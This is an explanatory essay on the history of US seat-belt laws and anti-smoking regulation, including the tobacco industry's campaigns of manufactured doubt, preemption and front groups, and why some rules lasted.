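In 1977 NHTSA again ordered carmakers to install passive restraints. The companies planned to comply mostly with automatic belts, which wrapped around the occupant when the door closed and cost less than airbags. Ronald Reagan's administration, which had promised the industry relief from regulation, rescinded the rule in 1981 before it took effect. Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the administration.

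Reagan's transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, now had to regulate even though the White House wanted less regulation. In July 1984 she issued a rule requiring carmakers to put automatic protection in 10 percent of their new cars from September 1986, and in all of them by September 1989. The requirement would lapse if, by April 1989, states containing two-thirds of the population had passed adequate belt laws. An adequate law needed, among other things, a fine of at least $25 and no exemptions except medical ones. Drivers could easily disconnect automatic belts, so Dole encouraged airbags by counting each car that had one as one and a half cars toward the quota.

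The department's estimates show why it treated belt laws and airbags as substitutes. Airbags alone would prevent about 6,190 deaths a year once every car had them. Belt laws in every state would prevent about 6,720 if 70 percent of people obeyed, but only 3,220 if 40 percent did. At the time, 12.5 percent wore belts. The laws would also start working at once and cost almost nothing, whereas airbags would take many years to reach every car.

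Critics called the exit clause a trapdoor. Nader, in *GM Seat Belt Drive Merely a Smoke Screen to Kill Air Bags*, pointed out that GM had once opposed compulsory installation of three-point belts but was now lobbying to make people wear them. Carmakers set up a group called Traffic Safety Now to campaign for belt laws state by state, and executives including Chrysler's Lee Iacocca lobbied legislators in person. One Illinois lawmaker could not recall a bill "this heavily lobbied in a long time". Some people accused GM of threatening to pass over states without a belt law when it chose the site of its Saturn car factory. GM called the accusation absurd.

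Insurers and safety groups also wanted seat-belt laws, but they did not want them to count toward the two-thirds. They therefore lobbied for laws that failed at least one of Dole's conditions. California's law included a clause that would cancel it if the department counted it. New Jersey set its maximum fine at $20 and let police enforce the law only after stopping a car for something else (secondary enforcement). By November 1985, 16 states had passed laws, nearly all of them compromises between the two camps. In September 1986 a federal appeals court noted that states with half the country's population had laws that apparently failed the conditions, and the new head of IIHS concluded that the passive-restraint rule would stand.

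The carmakers had failed to get rid of the rule, but by then some of them had begun to want airbags. Ford worried about lawsuits and about its reputation if it sold cars that left people unprotected. Few buyers chose the airbag as an extra, though. Ford offered one on the 1986 Tempo for $830 and had sold only 455 by February 1987. Ford told the government that it would supply airbags in very large numbers if it could keep its credit for cars with only a driver's airbag while it worked on one for the passenger. Insurers backed the request, Dole agreed in March 1987, and GM talked of nearly 3 million such cars a year by 1992. Federal law later made front airbags compulsory. The United States ended up with both airbags and belt laws, although Dole's rule had treated having both as unnecessary.

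### Resistance to the belt laws

The campaign for belt laws met resistance. David Hollister, who introduced Michigan's bill, received hate mail comparing him to Hitler, and a colleague warned that the government would ban smoking next. Opponents sold T-shirts with a belt printed across the chest. Legislatures in at least eight states rejected bills on principle. The number of states with belt laws reached 27 in 1986, but voters in Nebraska and Massachusetts then repealed theirs by referendum.

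New York's seat-belt law, the first in the country, took effect in December 1984 and allowed fines of up to $50. Nader writes in *Enforcement Key to Seat Belt Law* that it came about partly because legislators had just failed to raise the drinking age to 21 and were looking for another way to save lives on the road. He expected a public backlash, but officials said 70 percent of people were wearing belts within a year.

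Resistance to belt laws did not lead to widespread repeal. In 1994, when the government first surveyed belt use nationwide, 47 states had some kind of belt law and 58 percent of people were buckled, according to Polson, Werth and Enriquez in *The National Occupant Protection Use Survey*. NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) reports that 91.3 percent of adults in front seats now wear belts. New Hampshire is the only state that still lets adults ride unbelted. Nebraska and Massachusetts have belt laws again, though only with secondary enforcement.

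### Why the laws lasted

Drivers had not yet formed the habit of wearing seat belts when legislatures began to pass belt laws, so habit can't explain why they passed them. Belt use was no higher in 1984 than in the early 1970s, and people began to wear belts in large numbers after the laws passed. Habit probably helps explain why the laws are now so secure, since a driver who buckles up without thinking gives up nothing by obeying them.

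*The Detroit Bureau* calls the interlock a good idea whose time had not come. Attitudes had changed by 1984. Nearly every state had a law requiring restraints for small children, a popular movement was attacking drunk driving, and polls in Michigan, Delaware and Ohio showed majorities for belt laws. In 1972, by contrast, at least twelve legislatures had considered belt bills and none had passed one. But drivers don't always need years of preparation. The Australian state of Victoria made belts compulsory in December 1970, and use rose to 75 percent in its cities and 64 percent in the countryside. Car-occupant deaths in metropolitan Victoria fell by 24 percent in the first nine months compared with a year earlier. All of Australia had similar laws by January 1972. In the United States, the interlock seems to have delayed belt laws, since Congress cancelled the grants that might have brought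 some of them a decade sooner.

The burden on the driver matters more, and a belt law imposes a lighter one than the interlock did, even though it carries a fine. Someone who forgets the belt, or is only moving the car across the driveway, can still drive off and will probably not meet a police officer. The interlock kept the car from starting whenever a belt was unfastened, and when it broke down it could also strand drivers who had done nothing wrong. The first belt laws were weaker still, with the low fines and secondary enforcement that airbag supporters had wanted for their own reasons. That weakness may have helped keep the public calm, but it can't have been essential, because New York's stiffer law also lasted.

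Industry support probably did most to get the laws passed. Carmakers had campaigned to end the interlock, which they disliked, but they paid for the campaign for belt laws. The heads of Ford and GM had endorsed such laws in 1972 to no effect. Dole's rule gave carmakers a deadline and the prospect of a large saving, and it gave safety groups a reason to lobby for the same bills with different detailed provisions. Albaum thinks the rule did more than anything else to change opinion on belt laws. Legislators who were used to hearing companies and consumer advocates contradict each other now heard both ask for a law. The referendums, in which voters decided directly, showed that the industry's spending had limited influence.

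States kept their belt laws after the industry's deadline passed in April 1989, and a comparison with helmet laws suggests why. States had adopted both kinds of law partly because of an outside inducement, which was federal money for helmet laws and industry lobbying for belt laws. After the inducements ended, half the states gave up their helmet laws, while belt laws kept spreading. The two groups of users differed in how easily they could organize. Helmet laws applied to a few million people who rode together, read the same magazines and thought of themselves as motorcyclists. Belt laws applied to nearly every adult, most of whom felt mildly about them and had no organization to join. This suggests that rules on users are most at risk when the users are a small group with a strong identity. That is an inference from a handful of laws, and belts and helmets differ in other ways, including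 that a belt is easier to forget about once it is on.

The belt laws also kept their supporters. In the 1990s passenger airbags began to injure and kill children and small adults, and the best protection was to buckle up and put children in the back, so carmakers joined insurers in promoting belts. *Variety of Groups Backing Seat Belt Measure Shows Its Importance* (Claybrook, 2004) reported that more than 130 organizations, including carmakers and consumer groups, supported a federal bill to push states toward primary enforcement, which lets police stop a driver solely for not wearing a seat belt. A proposal described by Insurance Journal (2005) offered states that adopted primary enforcement a one-time grant worth five times their annual federal traffic-safety grant.

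Thirty-five states and the District of Columbia now have primary enforcement. In 2025, 91.9 percent of people in front seats there wore belts, compared with 88.7 percent in the other states, though other differences between the states may explain part of the gap. Stricter policing came after most states had accepted belt laws, and it raised belt use without reviving the anger of 1974.

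## Why did the first campaign against cigarettes collapse and the second last?

Around 1900, many American states banned the sale of cigarettes, but by the mid-1920s only Kansas still had a ban in force. The second campaign began half a century later and asked for much less, yet the share of American adults who smoke has since fallen by more than three-quarters.

### The state bans

In the 1870s most Americans who used tobacco chewed it or smoked pipes and cigars. In 1881 James Bonsack patented a machine that eventually rolled cigarettes 40 times as fast as a skilled worker. Cigarettes became cheap, and they were mild enough for a boy to inhale without feeling sick. The first group to call for a ban on cigarettes was the National Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU), which campaigned against alcohol, according to the U.S. Surgeon General's *A Historical Review of Efforts to Reduce Smoking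 in the United States*. In 1899 Lucy Page Gaston, a former schoolteacher and WCTU activist, founded the Anti-Cigarette League in Chicago. Its supporters included Henry Ford and the president of Stanford University. By 1901 it claimed 300,000 members, most of them schoolchildren, according to Tate's *Antismoking Movement Before 1950*.

Tate counts fifteen states that banned the sale, manufacture, possession or use of cigarettes, from Washington in 1893 to Utah in 1921, but that total overstates the bans' reach. Illinois lost its law within six months because it was unconstitutional, and Idaho's legislature repealed its ban in the same session that passed it. Only eight states banned sales to adults when the United States entered the First World War in 1917.

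*Social Reformers and Regulation* (Alston, Dupre and Nonnenmacher, 2000) found that reformers won bans where they faced little opposition, because few voters smoked or because the state had no cigarette industry and so no jobs to lose. The reformers were, in the paper's phrase, "preaching to the converted". A law that passes because few people smoke is vulnerable if many people later take up smoking, and by the 1930s cigarettes made up more than half of all the tobacco Americans used.

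The laws did little to stop this. Some shops sold matches at a high price and gave away cigarettes with them, while others sold the paper and the tobacco separately. In Kansas, according to the Kansas Historical Society's *Sinners and Saints*, merchants ignored the law and charged extra for importing cigarettes.

The reformers also had a weak medical case. Some of them blamed cigarettes for heart disease and emphysema, and later research proved them right. But most doctors thought moderate smoking was harmless, and lung cancer was rare until the 1930s. The campaigners mainly argued that cigarettes led boys to drink, drugs and crime. Thomas Edison blamed a substance in the smoke from cigarette paper for permanent damage to brain cells. A doctor claimed in 1930 that 60 percent of babies whose mothers smoked died before the age of two. Such claims hurt later researchers too. When the surgeon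 Alton Ochsner suggested in the 1930s and 1940s that smoking caused lung cancer, colleagues discounted the idea because they knew him as an anti-smoking enthusiast.

The campaign then lost its allies during the war. Congress ordered the War Department to put cigarettes in soldiers' rations, and the YMCA and the Salvation Army, which had both opposed smoking, helped hand them out. Gaston objected to the government's efforts to "dope up" soldiers and lost the leadership of the League in 1918. After the war, veterans' groups told legislators that the bans were unpatriotic. States also needed money, since national Prohibition had ended their income from liquor taxes and licenses. North Dakota, Iowa and Kansas began to tax cigarettes when they legalized them. Tate thinks the lost revenue did more to end the bans than the tobacco industry's lobbying.

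The war can't be the whole explanation. Indiana, Washington, Minnesota and Wisconsin had repealed their bans by 1915, two years before American soldiers went to France. The bans were probably already failing because hardly anyone enforced them and more people wanted cigarettes each year. The war then made the bans embarrassing to defend. Tate's lesson that "any successful social reform movement carries within it the seeds of a backlash" seems too strong for this case. Some of the opposition was angry, but shopkeepers were already ignoring the bans, so it didn't take much of a backlash to end them.

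The narrower laws against selling tobacco to minors did better. The WCTU had campaigned against these sales too, and by 1940 every state except Texas had such a law, though Louisiana and Wisconsin later repealed theirs as unenforceable.

### The medical evidence

In 1950 Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, published studies that compared the smoking habits of lung-cancer patients with those of other patients. In Doll and Hill's study, 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were nonsmokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men with other illnesses. Studies like these depend on what sick people remember, so researchers also followed healthy people to see who died. The American Cancer Society, which had the money and volunteers to do this on a large scale, tracked 187,766 white men aged 50 to 69 from 1952. These follow-up studies confirmed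 that smokers died at higher rates, especially from lung cancer and heart disease.

The public heard about the research through *Reader's Digest*, which ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton" in December 1952. Cigarette sales dipped, and the companies promoted filter cigarettes, whose market share rose from under 1 percent in 1952 to 73 percent in 1968. Medical opinion moved slowly. In 1959 the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief public-health doctor, called smoking the main cause of the rise in lung cancer. A few weeks later the journal of the American Medical Association (AMA) replied in an editorial that neither side had enough evidence to be so sure.

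Four health organizations asked President John F. Kennedy for a commission on smoking in 1961, and the next year Surgeon General Luther Terry appointed a committee to review the evidence. Terry let interested organizations, including the industry's Tobacco Institute, veto any proposed member, and he excluded anyone who had already taken a public position. The industry therefore had little ground for calling the members biased. The committee did no new research. In January 1964 it concluded that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men and that the danger justified "appropriate remedial action".

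People accepted that smoking was dangerous well before they acted on it. The share of Americans who agreed that smoking causes lung cancer rose from 41 percent in 1954 to 70 percent in 1970. But the smoking rate fell by only about half a percentage point a year from 1965, and total cigarette sales kept growing until the late 1970s. In 1964, 95 percent of doctors thought smoking was hazardous, but a quarter of them smoked. When four federal health officials went to Congress in 1969 to argue for stronger warnings, a congressman pointed out that all four were smokers, including the Surgeon General. Nicotine is addictive, and many smokers in the 1960s had not yet watched friends die from smoking, because most of the diseases it causes take decades to appear.

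### Free airtime

In 1965 Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packs, which most people in public health thought inadequate. The more effective measure came from a lawyer, John Banzhaf, who complained in 1966 to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that licenses broadcasters. Its Fairness Doctrine obliged stations to cover both sides of controversial public issues, and Banzhaf argued that cigarette commercials presented only one side of such an issue. In June 1967 the FCC agreed and ordered stations to give "significant" time to anti-smoking messages. Banzhaf expected the industry to appeal, so he appealed first, arguing that he should have won equal time. The ruling survived, and stations had to run one free anti-smoking message for every three cigarette commercials.

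Cigarette consumption fell while the messages ran, from about 4,290 per adult in 1966 to about 3,990 in 1970, according to government figures. It rose again, to about 4,150 in 1973, after the messages largely disappeared. The economist James Hamilton estimated in 1972 that the messages had cut sales by more than the commercials had raised them. This evidence suggests that the messages worked, but the real price of cigarettes also rose in the 1960s and fell in the 1970s, which would have lowered and then raised consumption too.

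If Hamilton was right, the companies were better off without any broadcast advertising. In 1969, facing a less friendly Congress, they agreed to give it up. The ban took effect at the start of 1971, and most of the free messages ended with it, because stations no longer had cigarette commercials to balance. The companies moved their money into print advertisements, sponsorship of sports events and, later, branded T-shirts and caps. The advertising ban has lasted more than fifty years, which makes it a clear case of durable regulation, though it may have made people smoke more for a few years.

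### Harm to other people

Until about 1970, campaigners mostly told smokers that they were hurting themselves. The American Cancer Society said in 1957 that people should have the facts and judge for themselves. It also avoided attacking tobacco companies then, partly because it raised money in tobacco-growing states. Such campaigns made it easy to reply that adults may do as they like with their own bodies.

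In 1971 Clara Gouin, a Maryland environmental activist whose father had died of lung cancer at 57, started Group Against Smokers' Pollution (GASP) with friends in a living room. The local lung association gave the group space, a mimeograph machine and a mailing list that reached lung associations all over the country (Nathanson 1999, *Social Movements as Catalysts for Policy Change*). By 1974 GASP had 56 local chapters in the United States, though Gouin's budget never exceeded $10,000 a year. In its newsletter, GASP called nonsmokers "involuntary victims" and argued that their right to clean air came before the smoker's right to a harmful habit. Members started small, asking for smoke-free meeting rooms, doctors' offices and natural food stores.

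The idea was old. A Non-Smokers' Protective League existed in 1911, and its leader had won a ban on smoking in the New York subway in 1909. But by 1971 nearly everyone had heard that smoke was dangerous to the smoker, and the civil rights and environmental movements had made it natural to demand protection from other people's conduct.

Arizona restricted smoking in some public places in 1973, and Minnesota required no-smoking areas in buildings open to the public in 1975. Other state legislatures were harder to persuade. California's activists narrowly lost statewide votes in 1978 and 1980, but they had won rules in Berkeley in 1977 and Los Altos in 1979. They concluded that the industry was much weaker in city councils than in statewide fights, so they concentrated on cities. By 1986 California had more than 75 local ordinances, and by 1990 the country had more than 400. Congress followed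 the cities. When federal regulators banned smoking on flights of up to two hours in 1983, Congress overturned the ban almost at once, but it imposed the same ban itself in 1987. By 1990 the ban effectively covered all domestic commercial flights.

Scientists had meanwhile found evidence that smoking harmed nonsmokers. A Japanese study in 1981 found more lung cancer among nonsmoking women whose husbands smoked. In 1986 the National Research Council estimated that secondhand smoke raised a nonsmoker's risk of lung cancer by about 30 percent, and the Surgeon General concluded that secondhand smoke caused disease. Nathanson argues that the movement didn't need this evidence to get going, since people demand much less proof of a risk when others impose it on them. A 1969 paper in *Science* calculated that people accept risks roughly 1,000 times greater when they choose them than when they have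 no choice. In 1974, 46 percent of Americans already thought that smoking endangered nonsmokers, and by 1987, 81 percent did. Nathanson's argument fits the early local rules well but the airline bans less well, because Congress reversed itself only after the 1986 reports.

### Cigarettes and guns

Nathanson asks why the movement against smoking achieved so much more than the one for gun control. Both took on products that millions of people used and films romanticized, and both faced rich opponents with allies in Congress. Nathanson concludes that a health movement succeeds when the public finds the danger credible, many different kinds of organization join in, and political opportunities arise while the opponent is vulnerable.

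The campaign against cigarettes met the test of credibility because medical researchers agreed that smoking was harmful, while scholars still disagreed about whether guns made people less safe. The public was divided about guns too, and in a 1993 poll 42 percent of Americans said that a gun in the house made it safer. Nobody thought that about cigarettes. Nonsmokers had also framed their cause as a matter of rights, but in the gun debate the owners could already claim the Second Amendment.

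The tobacco movement combined respectable charities such as the American Cancer Society with local activists such as GASP, who took steps the charities were too cautious to take. When the society went quiet in the 1970s, GASP and its allies kept going. Gun-control groups, by contrast, had few local members in the mid-1990s, and some wouldn't share mailing lists with each other. They grew after a famous shooting and shrank when news coverage faded. Many victims of gun violence were young Black men in poor city neighborhoods, but the movement was white and middle-class and had not recruited them.

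Smokers also never formed an organization comparable to the National Rifle Association, which had a large, loyal membership that it could mobilize to pressure legislators before a vote. The "smokers' rights" groups were mostly fronts for the industry. Smoking was seldom central to people's identity, so smokers were more like the ordinary drivers in the fights over seat belts than the motorcyclists in the fights over helmets. The tobacco companies also became easier to attack. They used more imported leaf, which annoyed the American farmers who had been their allies, and company documents that came out in 1994 showed that they had long known smoking was harmful and addictive.

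Nathanson's account is persuasive, but it covers only two movements, and Nathanson concedes some of its weaknesses. An opponent's vulnerability is hard to measure except by whether the opponent loses, so that condition can't predict much. Nathanson also judges each movement by its own stated goals, which favors the tobacco campaigners because they agreed on theirs. The first cigarette campaign offers a rough extra test. It brought together churches, employers, educators and temperance groups, but it lacked a credible medical threat and lost many of those supporters during the war. This suggests that a broad coalition needs a danger its members will still believe in when the cause becomes unpopular.

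### How far smoking fell

In 1965, 42.4 percent of American adults smoked cigarettes. The figure was 9.9 percent in 2024 and 9.1 percent in 2025, according to preliminary federal survey results that the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids cites in *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026). The decline was uneven across education levels. Nathanson found that in 1994 people who had not finished high school smoked at about the same rate as highly educated people had in 1966. The early activists were mostly well-educated professionals and were most successful with people like themselves.

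Holford and colleagues (2014) reconstructed the smoking histories of people born in different years and modeled what would have happened if smoking had continued on its course from before the 1964 report. They estimated that smoking killed 17.7 million Americans between 1964 and 2012, and that tobacco control prevented another 8 million early deaths, giving those people about 20 more years of life on average. "Tobacco control" here covers everything that lowered smoking after 1964, including plain news about the risk, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of any one law. DeCicca and Kenkel report in *The Economics of Tobacco Regulation* that economists still disagree considerably about how well the regulations worked. Higher taxes, smoke-free rules, public education and changing manners all came in together and probably strengthened each other, since a city council can more easily ban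 smoking in restaurants once most of its voters have stopped smoking.

Researchers have been able to isolate the effects of one program better than most. In 2000 the American Legacy Foundation, set up under the states' 1998 legal settlement with the tobacco companies, began a national advertising campaign for teenagers called "truth". Earlier campaigns had usually told young people that smoking was bad for them. The "truth" advertisements attacked the companies for deceiving their customers, so a teenager who wanted to defy adults could do it by refusing to smoke. One advertisement showed young people piling body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters.

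Farrelly and colleagues (2005) compared students in areas where many of the advertisements aired on television with students in areas where fewer did. Smoking among students in grades 8, 10 and 12 fell from 25.3 to 18.0 percent between 1999 and 2002, and they attributed about 22 percent of that fall, or roughly one and a half percentage points, to the campaign. The estimate is uncertain because exposure to the advertisements was not random and cigarette prices were rising at the same time. But smoking fell more where the advertisements ran more often, as one would expect if they worked.

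Government support for anti-smoking advertising and help with quitting is less secure than the ban on cigarette advertising or the smoke-free rules. These programs need new money every year, whereas a smoke-free restaurant costs the government almost nothing once customers expect it. The title of Stobbe's *America finally crushed smoking—then defunded the playbook* (2026) sums up what has happened to the federal programs.

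### Bans for the next generation

Some governments have returned to banning sales, in a form meant to avoid the old problem. A generational ban makes it illegal to sell tobacco to anyone born after a certain date, so the legal age rises by a year every year and current smokers can keep buying.

New Zealand passed the first national law of this kind in December 2022, covering people born in 2009 or later and starting in 2027. A new coalition government took office in late 2023 and repealed it in February 2024, before the ban began. The government was counting on tobacco tax revenue that it would have lost under the law to help pay for tax cuts. Legislators in North Dakota, Iowa and Kansas had also used cigarette taxes for revenue a century earlier. Because the ban had not begun, shops and smokers had not yet adjusted to it, a weakness it shared with the Medicare expansion.

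Britain chose the same birth date. A Conservative government proposed the ban in 2023, but the bill lapsed when the government called an election. The Labour government that followed revived it, and it became law in April 2026, as Partridge (2026) announced in *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*. From January 1, 2027, shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after January 1, 2009, according to the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024, since updated). Adults may not buy it for them either. The ban also covers cigarette papers, which shops in the American states once sold to get around the law.

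The oldest people affected by Britain's ban turn 18 on the day it begins, so nobody who can legally buy cigarettes now will lose the right to. That should keep opposition low at first. New Zealand's ban had the same feature and a new government still repealed it, but governments from both main parties have backed Britain's.

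## How did tobacco companies organize opposition, and what weakened it?

Shopkeepers and smokers undid the early cigarette bans without much organization. The second campaign faced a few large companies that began planning their resistance together in 1953 and continued for half a century.

### Research that kept the question open

In December 1953, a year after *Reader's Digest* publicized the link between smoking and lung cancer, the heads of the biggest American cigarette companies met public relations executive John W. Hill. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, because they could then amplify the scientists who doubted the link. On January 4, 1954, the companies ran an advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers.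 In it they denied that anyone had proved cigarettes caused lung cancer, promised to put their customers' health above every other business consideration, and announced a Tobacco Industry Research Committee to fund research.

Much of the research the committee funded was sound, but little of it tested whether cigarettes made people ill. A grant to study how cancer cells grow could produce good science and still let a spokesman say that the causes of cancer were unknown. The companies never had to show that cigarettes were safe, because an open question was reason enough to wait. A 1969 memo from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson includes the phrase "Doubt is our product". *The science of spin* calls such tactics "manufactured doubt", which it defines as deliberately misrepresenting knowable facts to promote an agenda.

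Tobacco companies' efforts to create doubt worked better on institutions than on the public, since most Americans accepted the link between smoking and lung cancer by 1970. In February 1964, a month after the Surgeon General's report, the AMA accepted $10 million from cigarette companies for further research and told federal regulators that packs did not need warning labels. Doubt also gave smokers a reason not to quit if they wanted one, though nobody can say how many kept smoking because of it.

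### A warning the companies could live with

Within a week of the 1964 report, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, moved to require warnings on cigarette packs, and several state legislatures began considering their own labeling laws. Nathanson thinks these moves did more than the report to make Congress act. The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965 required packs to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health" and barred states from requiring anything stronger. It also kept the FTC from requiring warnings in advertisements until mid-1969.

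The companies thus faced one mild label instead of possibly fifty different ones. The label later helped them argue in court that smokers who sued them had known the risk. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the 1969 version of the law blocked many claims that companies should have given stronger warnings in their advertising, although smokers could still sue for fraud. Between 1966 and 1976 Congress also left tobacco out of five other laws on hazardous or packaged goods, including the Consumer Product Safety Act.

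One clause of the 1965 law, which few people noticed at the time, worked against the companies by requiring the Surgeon General to report on smoking every year. Nathanson considers it the most important part of the law in the long run, because the reports gave the antismoking movement new evidence throughout the 1970s and 1980s.

### Moving the fight out of city hall

Campaigners were winning smoking restrictions from city councils, so the companies asked state legislatures to preempt local rules with weak statewide laws. Victor Crawford, a former lobbyist for the Tobacco Institute, the companies' trade association, told the AMA's journal in 1995 that preemption had always been the industry's first priority, because health advocates could not compete with its lobbyists at the state level.

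Legislators could vote for such a law and claim credit for doing something about smoking. More states adopted preemption during the 1990s, and it was probably the industry's most effective method because it did not depend on persuading the public. Some states later dropped it. The federal government counted 19 states that preempted local smoke-free rules at the end of 2004 and 12 at the end of 2009.

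Where legislatures had not clearly preempted cities, the companies sometimes sued, claiming that state law or the Constitution invalidated a local ordinance. Nixon, Mahmoud and Glantz, in *Tobacco industry litigation to deter local public health ordinances*, found that the companies usually lost. A small town might still drop its ordinance to avoid the cost of a lawsuit.

### Smokers' rights groups

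The companies also copied the nonsmokers' groups that were beating them. In 1989 a small group of smokers in Springfield, Illinois, attended a meeting about their rights. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Tobacco Industry's Smoke Screen* reports that the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds compiled the guest list, rented the hotel room, provided the cookies and ashtrays, and brought the speakers. The company was organizing 239 such meetings nationwide and did not advertise them, to avoid confrontations with local health groups. In 1993 Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, set up the National Smokers Alliance, which it presented as independent while providing almost all the money.

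Samuels (1991), written with Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine who campaigned against smoking, examined how these tactics fared in three California cities, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firms Mimic Grass-Roots Foes, Study Says* (1991). In Beverly Hills, an industry-backed restaurant association got the council to soften a total ban on smoking in restaurants. In Los Angeles, a restaurant group with some tobacco money helped defeat a smoking ordinance, while the health charities did little. In Sacramento, the American Lung Association prompted an ordinance and worked to pass it, and the council banned smoking in public places and workplaces despite the industry's opposition. Samuels and Glantz concluded that the companies won "more by default" than by outspending their opponents.

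Samuels and Glantz drew on only three cities, too few to establish a rule, and their conclusion suited a campaigner who wanted doctors to get involved. The Tobacco Institute denied that the industry had started the smokers' groups and said it had answered requests for help. But later events support Samuels and Glantz, since the companies had shut down the groups by the early 2000s after failing to stop local smoke-free laws from spreading.

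### Allies with other causes

Groups that objected to taxes and government in general were more useful. In 1989 the Tobacco Institute created a coalition against excise taxes that was meant to look like a project of labor unions and public interest groups with some business support. Tobacco companies were its main funders but rarely disclosed this, according to *The alcohol industry, the tobacco industry, and excise taxes in the US*. A former R.J. Reynolds organizer later said that anti-tax groups were natural allies because nobody had to defend tobacco to them.

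Internal company papers show that tobacco companies took the same approach with Citizens for a Sound Economy, a free-market group that David Koch of Koch Industries co-founded in 1984. The companies, mainly Philip Morris, gave it at least $5.3 million between 1991 and 2002. The group opposed cigarette taxes, workplace smoking rules and FDA regulation, and in 1999 a Philip Morris vice president credited it with generating several thousand calls to Congress against a federal lawsuit. It split in 2004 into Americans for Prosperity and FreedomWorks, which helped organize the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that emerged in 2009. Both successors also fought tobacco taxes and smoke-free laws.

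Tobacco money therefore helped build organizations that later supported the Tea Party, but this doesn't show that the companies created the movement. The papers came out through lawsuits against tobacco companies, so they reveal little about other funders, and the 2009 protests had other causes, such as the bank bailouts and the health-care bill. Tea Party supporters also largely disagreed with the industry about smoke-free laws. In a 2011 survey in states without such laws, 72 percent of people who identified with the Tea Party favored them, compared with 75 percent of the movement's opponents.

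### How much of the opposition was real?

In 1997 the board of health in Winthrop, Massachusetts, proposed ending tobacco sales. Philip Morris telephoned local smokers to tell them about the hearing, looking for people who were "articulate" and "strongly opposed", according to *Tobacco industry and public health responses to state and local efforts*. Between 200 and 400 people came, and most spoke or stood against the proposal. Retailers brought a petition with 2,600 signatures. The opponents were probably sincere, but many would have stayed home without the calls.

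Opposition to the British government's plan for plain cigarette packs depended more heavily on the companies. *Standardised tobacco packaging* found that the companies carried out 28 percent of the political activities against the plan themselves. Another 82 organizations that had received their money or support carried out 60 percent, and rarely mentioned the connection. Some of these organizations were civil society groups with no financial interest in how a cigarette pack looked.

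Tobacco companies seem mostly to have used their money to find people who already objected to tobacco control and make them look more numerous and more independent than they were. The companies could not make them as committed as the motorcyclists who fought helmet laws.

### Leaks and lawsuits

In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies testified to Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The next month Glantz received a box with thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson documents that a paralegal had secretly copied. In a 1963 memo, the company's chief lawyer had written, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug." Like GM's detectives, the documents shifted the argument from the product to the company's honesty, which the public could judge much more easily.

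Smokers had been suing since the 1950s, but the companies had almost never paid, partly because jurors thought smokers had chosen the risk. In May 1994 Mississippi tried a different claim, suing to recover what it had spent treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for the poor. The companies could hardly argue that the state had chosen the risk. Other states followed, and Minnesota's case forced the companies to hand over tens of millions of pages of documents.

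In 1997 the companies offered a national deal in which they would pay $368.5 billion and accept FDA regulation in return for protection against many lawsuits. The deal needed an act of Congress, and health groups were divided over the legal protection. The Senate bill dropped much of that protection, the companies attacked it as a tax increase, and it failed in June 1998.

In November 1998 the companies settled with 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years. They had already settled with the other four for about $40 billion. They agreed to give up billboards, cartoon characters and branded clothing, to close the Tobacco Institute and the research council that had grown out of the 1954 committee, and to put their documents online. Because the settlement was a contract, it needed no vote in Congress, and a new majority there could not simply repeal it. The companies raised cigarette prices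 to cover the payments, which also discouraged smoking.

The settlement did not require states to spend the money on preventing smoking, and the payments shrink as cigarette sales fall, which gives states a small financial interest in continued sales. New York receives more than $1 billion a year from the settlement and tobacco taxes. The American Lung Association gave the state's prevention programs an F (Colangelo, 2026, *Amid federal anti-tobacco cuts, NYS gets 'F' for prevention programs*).

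The federal government sued the major tobacco companies in 1999 under racketeering law, which prosecutors more often use against organized crime. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public. An appeals court had already barred the government from seeking their past profits, so the main penalty was an order to publish corrections on topics including addiction and secondhand smoke. After years of appeals, the first corrections appeared on television and in newspapers in November 2017, according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*. The ruling gave critics an official finding of fraud, but the leaked papers and the state lawsuits had already done most of the damage to the industry.

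### Should campaigners have accepted Philip Morris's help?

The FDA claimed authority over cigarettes in the 1990s, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never granted it. Philip Morris then supported a bill to grant that authority. Its main rivals opposed the bill and called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", since limits on advertising and new products would make it harder for them to win customers from a company with about half the market. Philip Morris also wanted to look respectable after the lawsuits, and probably preferred one predictable regulator to more years in court.

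The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids negotiated with Philip Morris and supported the resulting bill, as did the large health charities. They had watched Congress protect tobacco for forty years and doubted that a bill could pass against the whole industry. Michael Siegel, a public health researcher at Boston University, and other critics argued that FDA oversight would make cigarettes seem safer and protect Philip Morris from competition. The bill banned other cigarette flavors but left menthol for the FDA to deal with later. Seven former federal health secretaries protested in 2008 that this neglected Black smokers, most of whom smoked menthols.

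Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act by large majorities in June 2009. The act let the FDA set standards for cigarettes and review new tobacco products before sale, but not ban cigarettes outright or remove all their nicotine. Supporters were probably right that they could not have won these powers sooner without Philip Morris. Critics were right about menthol, because the FDA took until 2022 to propose a ban and never completed it.

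### The menthol rule

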